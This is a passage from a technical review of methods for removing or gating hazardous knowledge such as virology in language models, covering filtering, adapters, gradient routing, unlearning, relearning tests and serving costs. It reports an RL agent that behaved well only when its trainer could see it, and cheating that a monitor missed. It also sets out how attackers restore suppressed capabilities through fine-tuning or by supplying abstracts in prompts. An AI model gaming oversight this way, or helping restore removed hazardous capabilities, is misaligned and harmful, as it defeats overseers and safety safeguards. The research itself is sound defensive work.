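Averaging broke down with more than two domains, and merging got gradually worse. The jointly trained adapters still worked well with more than four.

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), who also studied adapters for access control, found in *PermDoRA* that the overlap between adapters' weight changes was a poor predictor of how well the adapters combined. This goes against the popular idea that overlap causes interference and that keeping the changes in separate directions should therefore help. Merging the directions and sizes of the changes separately worked no better than ordinary averaging. They suspect that the interference arises in the non-linear processing that all the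 adapters share. That is plausible, but their evidence is weak because, with either method, the merged Llama models answered only about 0.5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so the test could hardly have revealed a difference.

*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) describes a stricter separation, in which at most one randomly chosen adapter contributes to each number in a layer's output. The method scales up the remaining contributions so that their average over the random choices equals the plain sum. On average, it would therefore leave the double counting in the invented example unchanged.

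### Changing how the adapters train

A developer who trains all the adapters, as in FT-LoRA, can also prepare them for merging. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) limits how much each adapter can change the directions in which the frozen weights act most strongly. After merging with TIES, its adapters lost an average of 4.7 points in performance, compared with 13.8 for ordinary adapters. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) trains adapters progressively, which raised average accuracy on LLaMA-2-7B from 47.2% to 58.5% after a simple merge and from 62.2% to 67.2% after a more elaborate one. Both results suggest that FT-LoRA's adapters could combine much better than they did, although neither shows merging without loss.

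Another option is to train a small connection between finished adapters. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, do this with a method called READ. If adapter 1 covers virology and adapter 2, for cybersecurity, joins it, the second adapter's contribution to the weight matrix changes from $B_2A_2$ to

$$B_2\,(G_{22}A_2 + G_{21}A_1)$$

This stage trains only the small matrices $G_{22}$ and $G_{21}$. If $G_{22}$ is the identity matrix and $G_{21}$ is zero, the result is the plain sum. Otherwise, the second adapter can use the input directions in $A_1$, which respond to virology text, to reduce its own unwanted effect on that text. Adding a sixth skill to a 3-billion-weight model required training only 21,504 numbers.

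READ averaged 0.774 across four groups of language tasks and two models. The best of fourteen other merging methods, chosen separately for each case, averaged 0.702, and task arithmetic, which adds up scaled adapters, averaged 0.458. READ did worse than the best alternative in eight of 32 cases, all in one group of reasoning tasks. READ's connections need training data from both the old and new domains. Each profile would probably also need its own connections, because a cybersecurity version without virology access should not contain $A_1$, which learned from virology papers.

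### Choosing adapters for each question

The weight given to each adapter can change from text to text. *AC-LoRA*, another access-control system, compares a user's question with the documents behind each adapter that the user may access. It selects the closest adapters and uses the similarity scores to combine their responses. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) also sets the weights for each input and argues that interference matters little, because unrelated adapters get weights near zero. In the invented example, this would switch off the three adapters that disturb the virology text. It helps less with a question that needs both virology and cybersecurity, because both adapters must then be on.

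### Would these methods close the gap?

Joint training is the most likely to close the gap. A developer could freeze the filtered core as before and train one adapter on both virology and cybersecurity for the laboratory that needs both. The domains could still compete within that adapter. *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter on an equal mixture of five domains and found that 41% of the pairs of domains had conflicting gradients. Adjusting each domain's share of the training reduced this to 24%. Even with these conflicts, joint training lets the optimizer find a compromise between the domains, which adding up finished adapters does not.

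The drawback is the number of combinations. Covering all fifteen profiles that include at least one auxiliary domain would take about eight times as much adapter training as four single-domain adapters, because each domain belongs to eight profiles. If only a few customers need several domains, a developer could train just the combinations they ask for.

A less demanding option is to copy core robustness into the adapter phase. While the virology adapter trains, the program could attach a randomly chosen finished adapter with its weights frozen. The virology adapter would learn to work alongside the others without any of them learning from virology text. Nobody appears to have tried this with FT-LoRA.

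Scaling the adapters down would probably recover much of the core performance but not all of the retained domains. Nobody has applied any of these methods to the FT-LoRA models. Most of the studies also score task answers instead of measuring loss, so their gains can't be converted into compute ratios. For now, GRAM's advantage is that its four modules worked together without additional training or merging.

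## What happens when part of the data is unlabelled?

GRAM also did better than FT-LoRA when half of the training text had no label. Nearly all the other comparisons relied on a correct label for every batch, which a real pre-training corpus doesn't have. Web text mixes virology lecture notes, news reports and forum posts with everything else, and any classifier a developer uses to find them will miss some.

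Missing labels weaken filtering and FT-LoRA in the same way. Both methods treat unlabelled virology text as core data, so the model learns from it, and deleting FT-LoRA's virology adapter can't remove what the core has learned. The developer could drop all unlabelled text, but if half of the corpus has no label, that would also discard half of the general text.

### The test with half the labels removed

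Roland and colleagues ran this test on models with 400 million weights, using the usual core data and about 20 million tokens from each auxiliary domain. They removed the labels from half of all the text, which left about 10 million virology tokens unlabelled. For filtering and FT-LoRA, they treated the unlabelled half as core data.

On an unlabelled batch, GRAM uses the core and all four modules together to make the prediction, then updates all of them. Labelled batches follow the usual routing.

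With every module off, GRAM's forget ratio was 0.60, while filtering and FT-LoRA both scored 0.85. GRAM's core ratio was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99, but this accounts for almost none of the difference. Dividing forget by core, as before, gives 0.63 for GRAM and 0.86 for filtering. GRAM probably still falls short of filtering with perfect labels. In the scaling experiments, filtering with perfect labels scored 0.54 at 200 million weights and 0.49 at 800 million, measured on three of the four domains.

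The filtered model predicted the excluded domains much better than GRAM did with its modules off. This is more surprising given that the filtered model trained on only 10 million tokens of virology, while GRAM's core trained on about 25 million. GRAM oversampled its 10 million labelled virology tokens threefold, to about 30 million, and half of those also updated the core. The core's other 10 million virology tokens were unlabelled.

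One reason for caution is that Roland and colleagues changed GRAM's architecture for this test, which they found necessary for good performance. They cut the core MLP to 95% of the baseline's width and each module to 1.25%, or about 61 hidden units per block instead of the usual 512. They don't explain why this helped. Modules of the usual size would have made the MLP layers 42% wider on every unlabelled batch, which would have used more compute and might have taught the core to rely on the modules.

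Second, the test covered only the version with all modules off, so there is no retain score. Modules this small might not be much use to a biosecurity laboratory. When SGTM reserved 64 hidden units per layer for biology, the model was poor at biology even before those units were removed. GRAM may do better, because its core also learns from auxiliary text. So far, the test shows only that GRAM can produce the public version from half-labelled data.

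The core scores are also hard to interpret. Filtering with perfect labels scored only 0.92 on core data, lower than all three methods that had half the labels. Roland and colleagues think the unlabelled auxiliary text helped the other models with general text. That text is only about 0.5% of the data, which seems too little to explain a gap of 0.07. The 0.03 difference between GRAM and the alternatives may therefore not mean much.

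### Absorption

Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption, in which a module that has specialised in a subject takes up most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. They call this a hypothesis and haven't tested it directly. Cloud and colleagues proposed the mechanism in 2024, in three steps:

1. Labelled virology text trains the virology module, whose hidden units come to respond to virology in general.
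2. When the model trains on unlabelled virology text, those units respond to it as well and improve the prediction.
3. The remaining error is smaller, so the rest of the network has less to learn from the text.

The third step follows from the gradient of the loss. If $z$ is the score that the network gives the correct next token before it converts scores into probabilities, and $p$ is the resulting probability, then

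$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

Suppose the core alone would give the word "capsid" a probability of 0.2, making the gradient −0.8. If the virology module is on and raises the probability to 0.7, the gradient is −0.3. Every update to the core from this word depends on that gradient, which is now less than half as strong. The module's gradient shrinks too, but its virology units are active on this text, so their outgoing weights still get updated.

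Absorption requires the module to be on while the model trains on unlabelled text. Filtering has no module, and FT-LoRA's adapters don't exist yet when the core is trained, so neither method can benefit from absorption.

### A test with stories about trees

Cloud and colleagues tested partial labelling by training a model with 28 million weights on 400,000 short children's stories. The unwanted stories were those that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They removed the labels from a random share of these and treated those stories as ordinary. They used the Expand, Route, Ablate method, adding 64 hidden units to each of the first five layers.

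Whenever some labels were missing, deleting the extra units raised the loss on tree stories by more than filtering did, even after the researchers fine-tuned each model on 64 tree stories. Deleting the same units from a control model trained without routing had almost no effect, so the routing was responsible for the rise in loss.

DEMix, which gives each domain a separate expert and runs only one at a time, failed this test. Unless every tree story had a label, deleting the tree expert made the model better at tree stories. The tree expert had trained only on the labelled ones, while the other expert had trained on all the ordinary stories and the unlabelled tree stories. This fits the absorption account, because the tree expert never ran on an unlabelled story and so couldn't learn from any.

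The method also damaged the model's general ability, and routing more text caused more damage. Sample stories from similar models show this. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the filtered model wrote mostly fluent English but turned the oak into a character called Bob who goes shopping for thread. The routed model wrote broken sentences, and it made some mistakes even in a story about a kind girl. General damage therefore probably caused part of its high loss on tree stories.

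Cloud and colleagues also worried that their settings could raise the loss without confining anything, because they pushed the original units away from predicting words typical of tree stories. But compared with the filtered model, the routed model was better on the words they had routed and worse on the others, which is the opposite of what direct suppression would cause.

### Gradients on unlabelled text

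Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the model's gradients. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the capability to remove. SGTM lets labelled Spanish text update only the reserved weights, which here were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP hidden units in each layer. The training labels were all correct. They then ran test stories through the trained model without masking and measured the gradient for each group of weights, relative to the size of the weights.

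Spanish stories mainly updated the Spanish weights, and English stories mainly updated the other weights. The Spanish weights also received much stronger updates from Spanish stories than from English ones, as expected from the first two steps of absorption.

The evidence for the third step is weaker. The shared weights received only slightly larger updates from English text than from Spanish. If they had little left to learn from Spanish text, the difference should have been larger. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update also matters, since the shared weights can receive a large update without learning any Spanish. That is plausible, but they haven't measured it. They also measured gradients only in a finished model, so we can't tell from them how early in training the Spanish weights start to take over.

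### How much leaks into the shared weights

A more direct approach is to measure how much Spanish the model still knows after the developer deletes the Spanish weights. Shilov and colleagues express this as an amount of text. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus various amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. This let them convert the loss of an SGTM model into the number of Spanish tokens that would have taught an ordinary model as much. Leakage is the ratio

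$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

A leakage of 1 means that the remaining weights learned as much from the unlabelled text as an ordinary model would have. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition.

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the part of the network meant to hold Spanish was removed, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage, which is the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, was therefore 0.67%. At this model size, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled.

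To match this, a filter would have to catch 99.87% of the Spanish text, letting through only 965,000 of the full collection's 718 million tokens. SGTM got the same result with labels for 80% of the text.

Whatever share of the Spanish was unlabelled, leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though even the largest is tiny by current standards. The number of reserved units per layer stayed the same, so the larger models didn't simply have more room for Spanish. But they also trained on more text, including more labelled Spanish, so the improvement could come from longer training as well as size.

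The leakage figures may be too low, because Shilov and colleagues left out the correction for artificially low probabilities that they used in their other experiments. Even if leakage is below 1%, the model may retain more than 1% of the ability, because a model learns fastest from the first tokens of a new language. Spanish is also an easy subject to confine, because it shares far fewer words with English than virology does with general biology.

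### Biology on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia without adding artificial errors to the labels. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and each article got only its highest-scoring topic. A biography of a botanist or an article about fisheries can therefore contain biology without being labelled as biology.

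At any given loss on general topics, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than models trained with either the weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, or the strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM also kept some of the medicine that the strict filter removed, while learning less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model did. The results were similar when the researchers removed military topics instead.

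Absorption would explain this well, because biology in a medical article would activate the reserved weights, which would then take up part of the learning. But nobody has counted how much biology the other articles contain, so this explanation is inferred from the losses. SGTM's advantage in the finished models was also small. Its compute penalty on biology was 99%, compared with 95% and 96% for the filters.

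### Could the model just be weaker?

SGTM finished with a higher loss on general topics than either filter, so its high loss on biology could partly reflect a model that is weaker overall.

Shilov and colleagues dealt with this mainly by recording both losses throughout training and comparing SGTM with a filtered model at the point where the two were equally good at general text. In the bilingual test with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM's final English loss was about the same as that of the model trained with a 99% filter four fifths of the way through its training. SGTM was worse at Spanish than the filtered model was at that point. The Wikipedia result above also compares models at equal general loss, so it can't be explained by SGTM being a weaker model overall.

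The average loss on biology rose because the loss increased moderately across many words, not because a few words had extreme losses. This suggests that the model lost a broad range of biology knowledge.

A third check was less favourable to SGTM. The researchers took filtered models from the point in training where their general loss matched the SGTM model's, then fine-tuned these and the SGTM model on biology. The SGTM model took about as long as the weakly filtered model to relearn the subject, but its loss fell faster at first. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the removal may be superficial. SGTM's lead over the weak filter therefore probably overstates how much more biology knowledge it actually removed.

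### Random gaps and systematic errors

In both the GRAM test and the tree stories, the missing labels were spread evenly over the unwanted text. Unlabelled virology papers came from the same source as labelled ones and discussed the same viruses in the same vocabulary. These conditions are ideal for absorption because units that respond to the labelled papers will also respond to the unlabelled ones.

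Real classifiers make systematic errors. A classifier trained on virology research papers will find most other such papers but may miss a vaccine factory's manual or a discussion among amateur biologists. A virology module trained on the papers the classifier found might respond only weakly to the manual, and the core would then learn more of the manual's content.

Some evidence suggests that absorption reaches beyond the labelled examples. Cloud and colleagues removed virology from a model by routing only 20 words and word fragments, then retrained the repaired model on two virology examples. Its loss on hazardous biology text was still 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 for web text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the measurement lowered the first figure only to 0.171. So the effect extended to words that had never been labelled, although many of them occur in the same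 sentences as the labelled ones.

Cloud and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to walk to diamonds and avoid ghosts on a small grid. The trainer could only sometimes see which of the two the agent had reached, and the agent knew when. Ordinary training taught it to avoid ghosts when the trainer could see and to walk to nearby ghosts otherwise. With routing, the part of the network responsible for diamonds did about as well at 5% visibility as the other methods did at 30%. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, routing also worked with a monitor that always missed certain kinds of cheating, but those kinds rarely developed in the main experiment.

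For pre-training, the Wikipedia experiment is the best evidence because its classifier made real errors. But it covered only one small model and two subjects, and Wikipedia articles are much more uniform than web pages.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem for GRAM than missing ones. With the settings in this test, GRAM attaches a module to only one core batch in five and picks it at random from four. If a classifier confidently labels virology texts as core data, the virology module will therefore be on for about one in 20 of them. For the rest, the module can't absorb anything, and the core learns from the text as it would in an ordinary model. SGTM has the same weakness because it switches off the reserved weights for text labelled as other subjects.

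The bilingual experiments didn't test this kind of error, because all the text labelled as English was English. In the Wikipedia data, only a tenth of the non-biology text was labelled as core. A developer using either method should probably also label text as core only when the classifier's confidence is very high.

Shilov and colleagues tested the opposite error, in which the classifier labels English stories as Spanish. They varied the rates of false alarms and missed Spanish stories together. SGTM generally removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did, unless the classifier found every Spanish story. Its advantage was largest when the classifier found 40 to 80% of them. SGTM harmed English performance most when the classifier was accurate, so the case for routing weakens as the labels improve.

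### Sorting the text before training

The half-label test puts FT-LoRA at a disadvantage because it assumes the developer does nothing about the unlabelled text. With 10 million tokens of labelled virology, the obvious step is to train a classifier to label the rest. That should be easy in this dataset, since most of the core data is web pages and code, which look nothing like virology papers. FT-LoRA would then probably score close to its result with full labels, which is better than the 0.60 that GRAM achieved with half the labels.

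Classification is much harder in a real corpus. The hazardous-biology classifier that Shilov and colleagues cite flags more harmless than hazardous text, and the problem gets worse for rarer subjects. If virology made up 0.25% of a corpus, a virology classifier with the same error rates would flag about 5% of all the text, and only about one in 20 flagged texts would be virology.

With FT-LoRA, the developer can train the adapter on the flagged text, so that text isn't wasted. But the public version would still miss all the harmless text that the classifier flagged by mistake. With GRAM, the developer could leave doubtful text unlabelled and train every module on it along with the core. The public version could then still learn the general content, while the virology module absorbed some of the more specialised content. This may matter more in practice than the result with half the labels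 missing at random.

A developer could also sort the documents with language models, by training a small core model and a small virology adapter on labelled text and then measuring how much the adapter lowers the loss on each unlabelled document. A large drop would suggest that the document is about virology. Absorption relies on much the same signal during training, but sorting beforehand gives the developer explicit labels to check and correct. Roland and colleagues don't report trying either kind of sorting.

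The developer could also keep the most doubtful documents out of the core's training, then use them to train several modules together on the frozen core. This is the combination of routing and adapters described earlier. It is practical only for a small part of the corpus, because the core would never learn from these documents.

GRAM could use the same classifier as FT-LoRA, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same imperfect labels, but nobody has published one. The classifier's remaining errors would mostly be on documents that look unlike the labelled examples, where absorption is likely to be weakest.

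## Does deleting the module remove the capability?

A model without its virology module predicts the text of virology papers badly, but the remaining weights may still contain most of the knowledge in a form the model no longer uses. In that case the developer has only suppressed the capability, and an attacker with the weights could restore it with little training. If the weights no longer contain the knowledge, the attacker has to teach the model virology again.

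Suppression is the usual result of unlearning methods, which modify a finished model that has already learned the unwanted subject. Two of them serve as comparisons in the routing experiments. MaxEnt makes the model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible, while ordinary training on wanted text protects everything else. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on the numbers inside the network. On unwanted text it pushes the internal state $h$ of one layer towards a random direction $u$, and on wanted text it keeps the state close to its original value $h_0$:

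$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x_{\text{unwanted}}) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_{\text{wanted}}) - h_0(x_{\text{wanted}})\rVert^2$$

The constant $c$ sets how far the state moves, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects other text. After this training, the later layers receive nonsense whenever the text is about the unwanted subject. But when Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to their Wikipedia model, it changed only the MLP weights in three of the 16 layers, about a tenth of all the weights. Any knowledge of biology in the other weights stayed there, so an attacker mainly had to undo the shift in the state.

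### Fine-tuning on half a million tokens

Elicited forget performance is a model's score on the excluded domain after fine-tuning on a small sample of it. The measure is meant to show whether a capability has been removed or only suppressed. For the 800-million-weight models, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 sequences per domain, about 0.5 million tokens, at a quarter of the peak pre-training learning rate. That should be enough to restore much of a capability that is only suppressed.

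That is what happened with MaxEnt, which lost most of its apparent forgetting. GRAM, FT-LoRA and filtering all resisted the fine-tuning to a similar degree. The researchers published these scores only as a bar chart, but they give exact figures for the children's stories, where the test was smaller. There they fine-tuned for 75 steps on 128 sequences per topic, or at most 33,000 tokens:

| Method | Forget | Elicited forget | Elicited forget divided by core |
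|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| FT-Full | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

The filtered models were never trained on the topics, so their gain of 0.09 is roughly what a model can learn from the sample without prior knowledge. GRAM gained the same amount, which suggests that its core did not hold much hidden knowledge of the topics. MaxEnt gained 0.14 and ended almost level with the baseline. FT-LoRA has the lowest elicited score, but its advantage disappears in the last column, so the low score, like its forget scores, seems to reflect a weaker model overall.

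Good methods are hard to tell apart on the stories, since even a filtered model got back to 0.87. On the real data, which is a harder test, resistance grew with model size for GRAM, FT-LoRA and filtering. Part of that trend comes from the design. The attacker's sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew, so it was about 22% of a domain's text for the 50-million-weight model and 0.2% for the 5-billion-weight one. A fixed sample is reasonable, because an attacker's collection of papers doesn't grow with the model, but it tests only an attacker with few papers.

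### Relearning until the capability is back

Shilov and colleagues ran the test the other way round. They kept fine-tuning until each model's loss on biology had fallen to that of an ordinary model, and counted the biology text this took. They updated all the weights and used equal amounts of biology and other articles:

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
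| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The ordinary model had trained on about 137 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model needed two thirds of that amount, which is close to learning the subject again, while the RMU model needed only a tenth of the original amount. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap in their medical experiments, where filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

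SGTM's model was slightly worse than the filtered ones on general topics, but this doesn't explain its resistance to relearning biology. In the check described earlier, a weakly filtered model that was no better on general topics took about as long to relearn it. The check is also no evidence that SGTM removes biology more deeply than filtering does.

### Why the token counts differ so much

These token counts don't carry over from one study to another. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models still resisted relearning this material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of it. By contrast, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights without the most medical fifth of the training text. That model matched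 the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, after only 100,000 tokens of further training.

Much of this difference probably comes from the target each attack had to reach. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it was not especially good at predicting medical papers. A filtered model could match it partly by learning how such papers are written. In the Wikipedia experiment, the ordinary model had trained on the same kind of articles as the test, so a filtered model could not catch up this way. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions, and knowing how papers are written helps little with those. Glarou and Jaggi also gave the attacker whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest.

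The main result is that adding gradient ascent during training works better than filtering alone. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical text, which pushes the weights towards a higher loss on that text. The 1-billion-weight model then needed 2.09 million tokens to regain the PubMed loss, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Its loss on general text was only 0.01 above the unfiltered model's. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised the requirement only to 0.15 million tokens.

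It is unclear whether a core that resists fine-tuning would suit access control, and nobody has tried combining one with FT-LoRA. The developer would have to train the FT-LoRA adapter on the same core that an attacker would fine-tune, so the resistance that blocks the attacker might also keep the adapter from learning virology.

### What each method guarantees

If the labels are correct, FT-LoRA's core is a filtered model by construction, and the developer can establish this from the training records without attacking the model. To release the weights, the developer has to leave the adapters out of the file, because switching them off isn't enough. The guarantee that the core is filtered covers only the labelled papers, not any virology the core learned from ordinary web pages.

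GRAM does not guarantee that deleting the module removes the capability, because its auxiliary spread of 0.5 means that about half of the auxiliary batches update the core. The evidence for removal is that one kind of fine-tuning recovered about as much of the capability from GRAM as from a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that tests like these give only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. A better attack might find traces of the virology papers in GRAM's core, but not in FT-LoRA's, which contains none.

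A developer could get the same guarantee from GRAM by setting both the auxiliary spread and the core robustness to 0. An auxiliary spread of 0 keeps auxiliary text from updating the core. The core robustness must also be 0 because a virology module attached to a core batch affects the core's gradients. With both at 0, the core trains only on core data, with no modules attached. The drawback is that general performance would get worse whenever a module was on, as it did in the children's stories when core robustness was 0.

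There is some direct evidence that knowledge is easier to erase when we know where it is stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used gradient masks to write the personal details of invented people into chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They then tried to erase the details with three standard unlearning methods and with a simple method restricted to the chosen weights. They scored how well each method's changes matched those weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In the smaller model, the best standard method scored 0.515 and the restricted one 0.915.

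To try to recover the erased details, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models to answer questions about other invented people, then asked for the details up to 200 times. Models edited with the restricted method leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best standard method protected phone and licence numbers just as well. The restricted method edited the chosen weights instead of deleting them, so the experiment supports the idea behind GRAM without testing GRAM itself.

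All these guarantees apply to the model as it leaves pre-training. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the instruction data includes detailed answers about viruses, training the core on it would restore some knowledge of virology, so the developer would have to label that data too. Rathi and Radford's models with token-level filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so the common worry that a model that knows little about a subject might be harder to teach to refuse questions about it looks less serious.

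### What even a filtered model allows

Even perfect removal doesn't stop an attacker from teaching the capability again, which can take little data and training. FT-LoRA's virology adapters bring the filtered core to a compute ratio of 0.95 on virology with about 40 million tokens of papers and 0.5% of the updates in the whole training run. Anyone with the public version's weights and the same papers could get a similar result.

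In discussing their own result, O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, so they expect getting good data to be harder than running more steps. The documents and test questions behind their experiments, from a project called WMDP, cost over $200,000 to produce. The difficulty of getting data offers weak protection for knowledge in published virology papers and stronger protection for knowledge that few people have written down.

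Biological models raise the same problem. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), earlier researchers improved some dual-use abilities of the genetic model Evo 2 by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data. Nobody knows how much of the lost ability this restored, because no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data exists for comparison.

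A user can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal state on harmful text, prevented this, but every defence they tested failed against fine-tuning combined with the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness, and nothing in GRAM or FT-LoRA would prevent it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls filtering one of the most durable defences but recommends combining it with others.

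This weakness could be useful to a developer who keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving vetted users a model that can search a restricted database, and everyone else the same model without that access. A biosecurity laboratory could then use the model to work with virology papers without a virology module. But looking up passages is probably a poor substitute for training when a question draws on many papers.

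Overlap between subjects is a more basic limit. If vaccine research and weapons research depend on the same facts, no arrangement of modules can provide one without the other. Overlap affects even simple filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's 1-billion-weight model, filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27. It also raised the loss by 0.44 on biology questions, which they wanted to keep, but by only 0.03 on general questions.

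Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Removing toxic text from the training data has sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge. If so, modules would work better for virology than for, say, a willingness to deceive.

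### Tests on tasks

Most of the evidence on GRAM, FT-LoRA and SGTM consists of loss measurements, but several related studies also tested models' answers to questions. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on its four-option questions, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a separate test, they showed no options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test, with no measurable loss of ability in other subjects.

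Results were similar for free-form answers. When another model graded answers to Rathi and Radford's health questions, those from the model trained with token-level filtering were a tenth as likely to be correct and a quarter as likely to be relevant or coherent. Filtering whole documents had a milder effect, so a model can look well filtered and still answer many questions. For knowledge confined to part of a network, the closest test is Ghosal and colleagues' set of 200 fill-in-the-blank questions about the Harry Potter novels. With the neurons assigned to the novels turned off, their model scored the same as one that had never trained on the books.

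A low task score, like a high loss, doesn't reliably show whether a capability has been removed or only suppressed. Before any fine-tuning, RMU made Glarou and Jaggi's 1-billion-weight model worse at medical questions than suppression during pre-training did, yet an attacker needed only a fourteenth as much text to undo RMU. In O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, circuit breaking initially outperformed filtering, but fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text soon made circuit breaking ineffective, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

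A convincing test would therefore be to fine-tune the model and then ask it questions. Roland and colleagues have published no task results for GRAM or FT-LoRA, before or after fine-tuning. Their models, with 2 and 5 billion weights, are larger than the ones on which Rathi and Radford got informative exam scores, so they may already be capable enough for such a test.

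## What does each approach cost to train, serve and change?

A developer has to pre-train five times to offer the five main profiles as filtered models. GRAM and FT-LoRA each need about one run. FT-LoRA's four single-domain adapters take about 2.5% of a run. If adding them together works too poorly, the developer could train a separate adapter for every combination of domains, which would raise that figure to about 20%.

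Roland and colleagues gave every method except filtering the same compute as the baseline, so the scores reported so far account for the compute used to train the modules.

### How the comparison equalises compute

A model with modules does more work per token than the baseline, because the extra weights take part in some of its predictions. Roland and colleagues compensate by training it on slightly less text. They approximate compute as the number of tokens times the number of weights active on each token. If the model processes $L_{\text{core}}$ tokens with the core alone and $L_{\text{aux}}$ tokens with one module on, the planned run costs

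$$F = L_{\text{core}}\,P_{\text{core}} + L_{\text{aux}}\,(P_{\text{core}} + P_{\text{aux}})$$

where $P_{\text{core}}$ is the number of core weights and $P_{\text{aux}}$ the number in one module. They then multiply both training lengths by

$$\lambda = \frac{L_{\text{base}}\,P_{\text{base}}}{F}$$

The correction is small for the 800-million-weight model. Each module has 49.2 million weights and, with the settings described earlier, is on for 2,260 of every 10,000 batches. The average number of active weights is $800 + 0.226 \times 49.2 = 811.1$ million, so $\lambda$ is $800/811.1$, or 0.986. GRAM's run ends about 220 million tokens early. That is more text than the four auxiliary domains supply together, but the cut is spread proportionally across domains, so each loses only 1.4% of its training.

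The researchers may not have made the full cut. Their formula counts a module's compute on auxiliary text, but their description doesn't mention general text with a module attached, which accounts for most of the 2,260 batches. If they left those batches out, $\lambda$ was 0.998 and GRAM got about 1.2% more compute than the baseline. That extra compute is about the size of GRAM's lead over FT-LoRA on core data, which was already too small to mean much.

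The formula also counts as much compute for a frozen weight as for a trained one. About a third of the arithmetic in an ordinary training step computes the gradients of the weights, and FT-LoRA can skip most of that for its frozen core. This would save less than 1% of the run's compute at 800 million weights. On the children's stories, where the adapter phase takes about a quarter of all steps, it would save about 8%, which FT-LoRA could have used to train its weak core. GRAM also freezes its core at times, but for far fewer steps.

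GRAM uses the same amount of arithmetic as the baseline but needs more memory. It keeps all four modules in memory for the whole run, along with the optimizer's two running averages for each weight. The weights and averages together take up about 25% more memory than they do in the baseline.

### Storing and running the modules

The module sizes give the following totals at 800 million weights:

| Method | Pre-training runs for five profiles | Weights active with virology on | Weights stored for five profiles |
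|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 | 800 million | 4 billion |
| FT-Full | About 1 | 800 million | 4 billion |
| GRAM | About 1 | 849 million | 997 million |
| FT-LoRA | About 1 | 849 million | 997 million |

GRAM and FT-LoRA need a quarter of the storage of separate models. Compared with a filtered model, they use 6% more weights to answer the biosecurity laboratory and no more to answer the public. A developer could avoid FT-LoRA's extra 6% by merging the virology adapter into the frozen matrices, but this creates another complete model, so it makes sense only for a profile that many customers use. A GRAM module can't be merged into the core this way because it adds hidden units.

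For a provider, the bigger saving comes from sharing hardware. To produce a token, a processor must read all the active weights from memory, and one reading can serve many requests at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 requests arrive together and 3 come from vetted virologists. With filtered models, those 3 need their own model, so the servers read 1.6 billion weights to produce a token for all 100 requests. The virology model also sits idle whenever no virologist is using it. With GRAM, all 100 requests go through the core together and the virology module processes only the 3, so the servers read 849 million weights.

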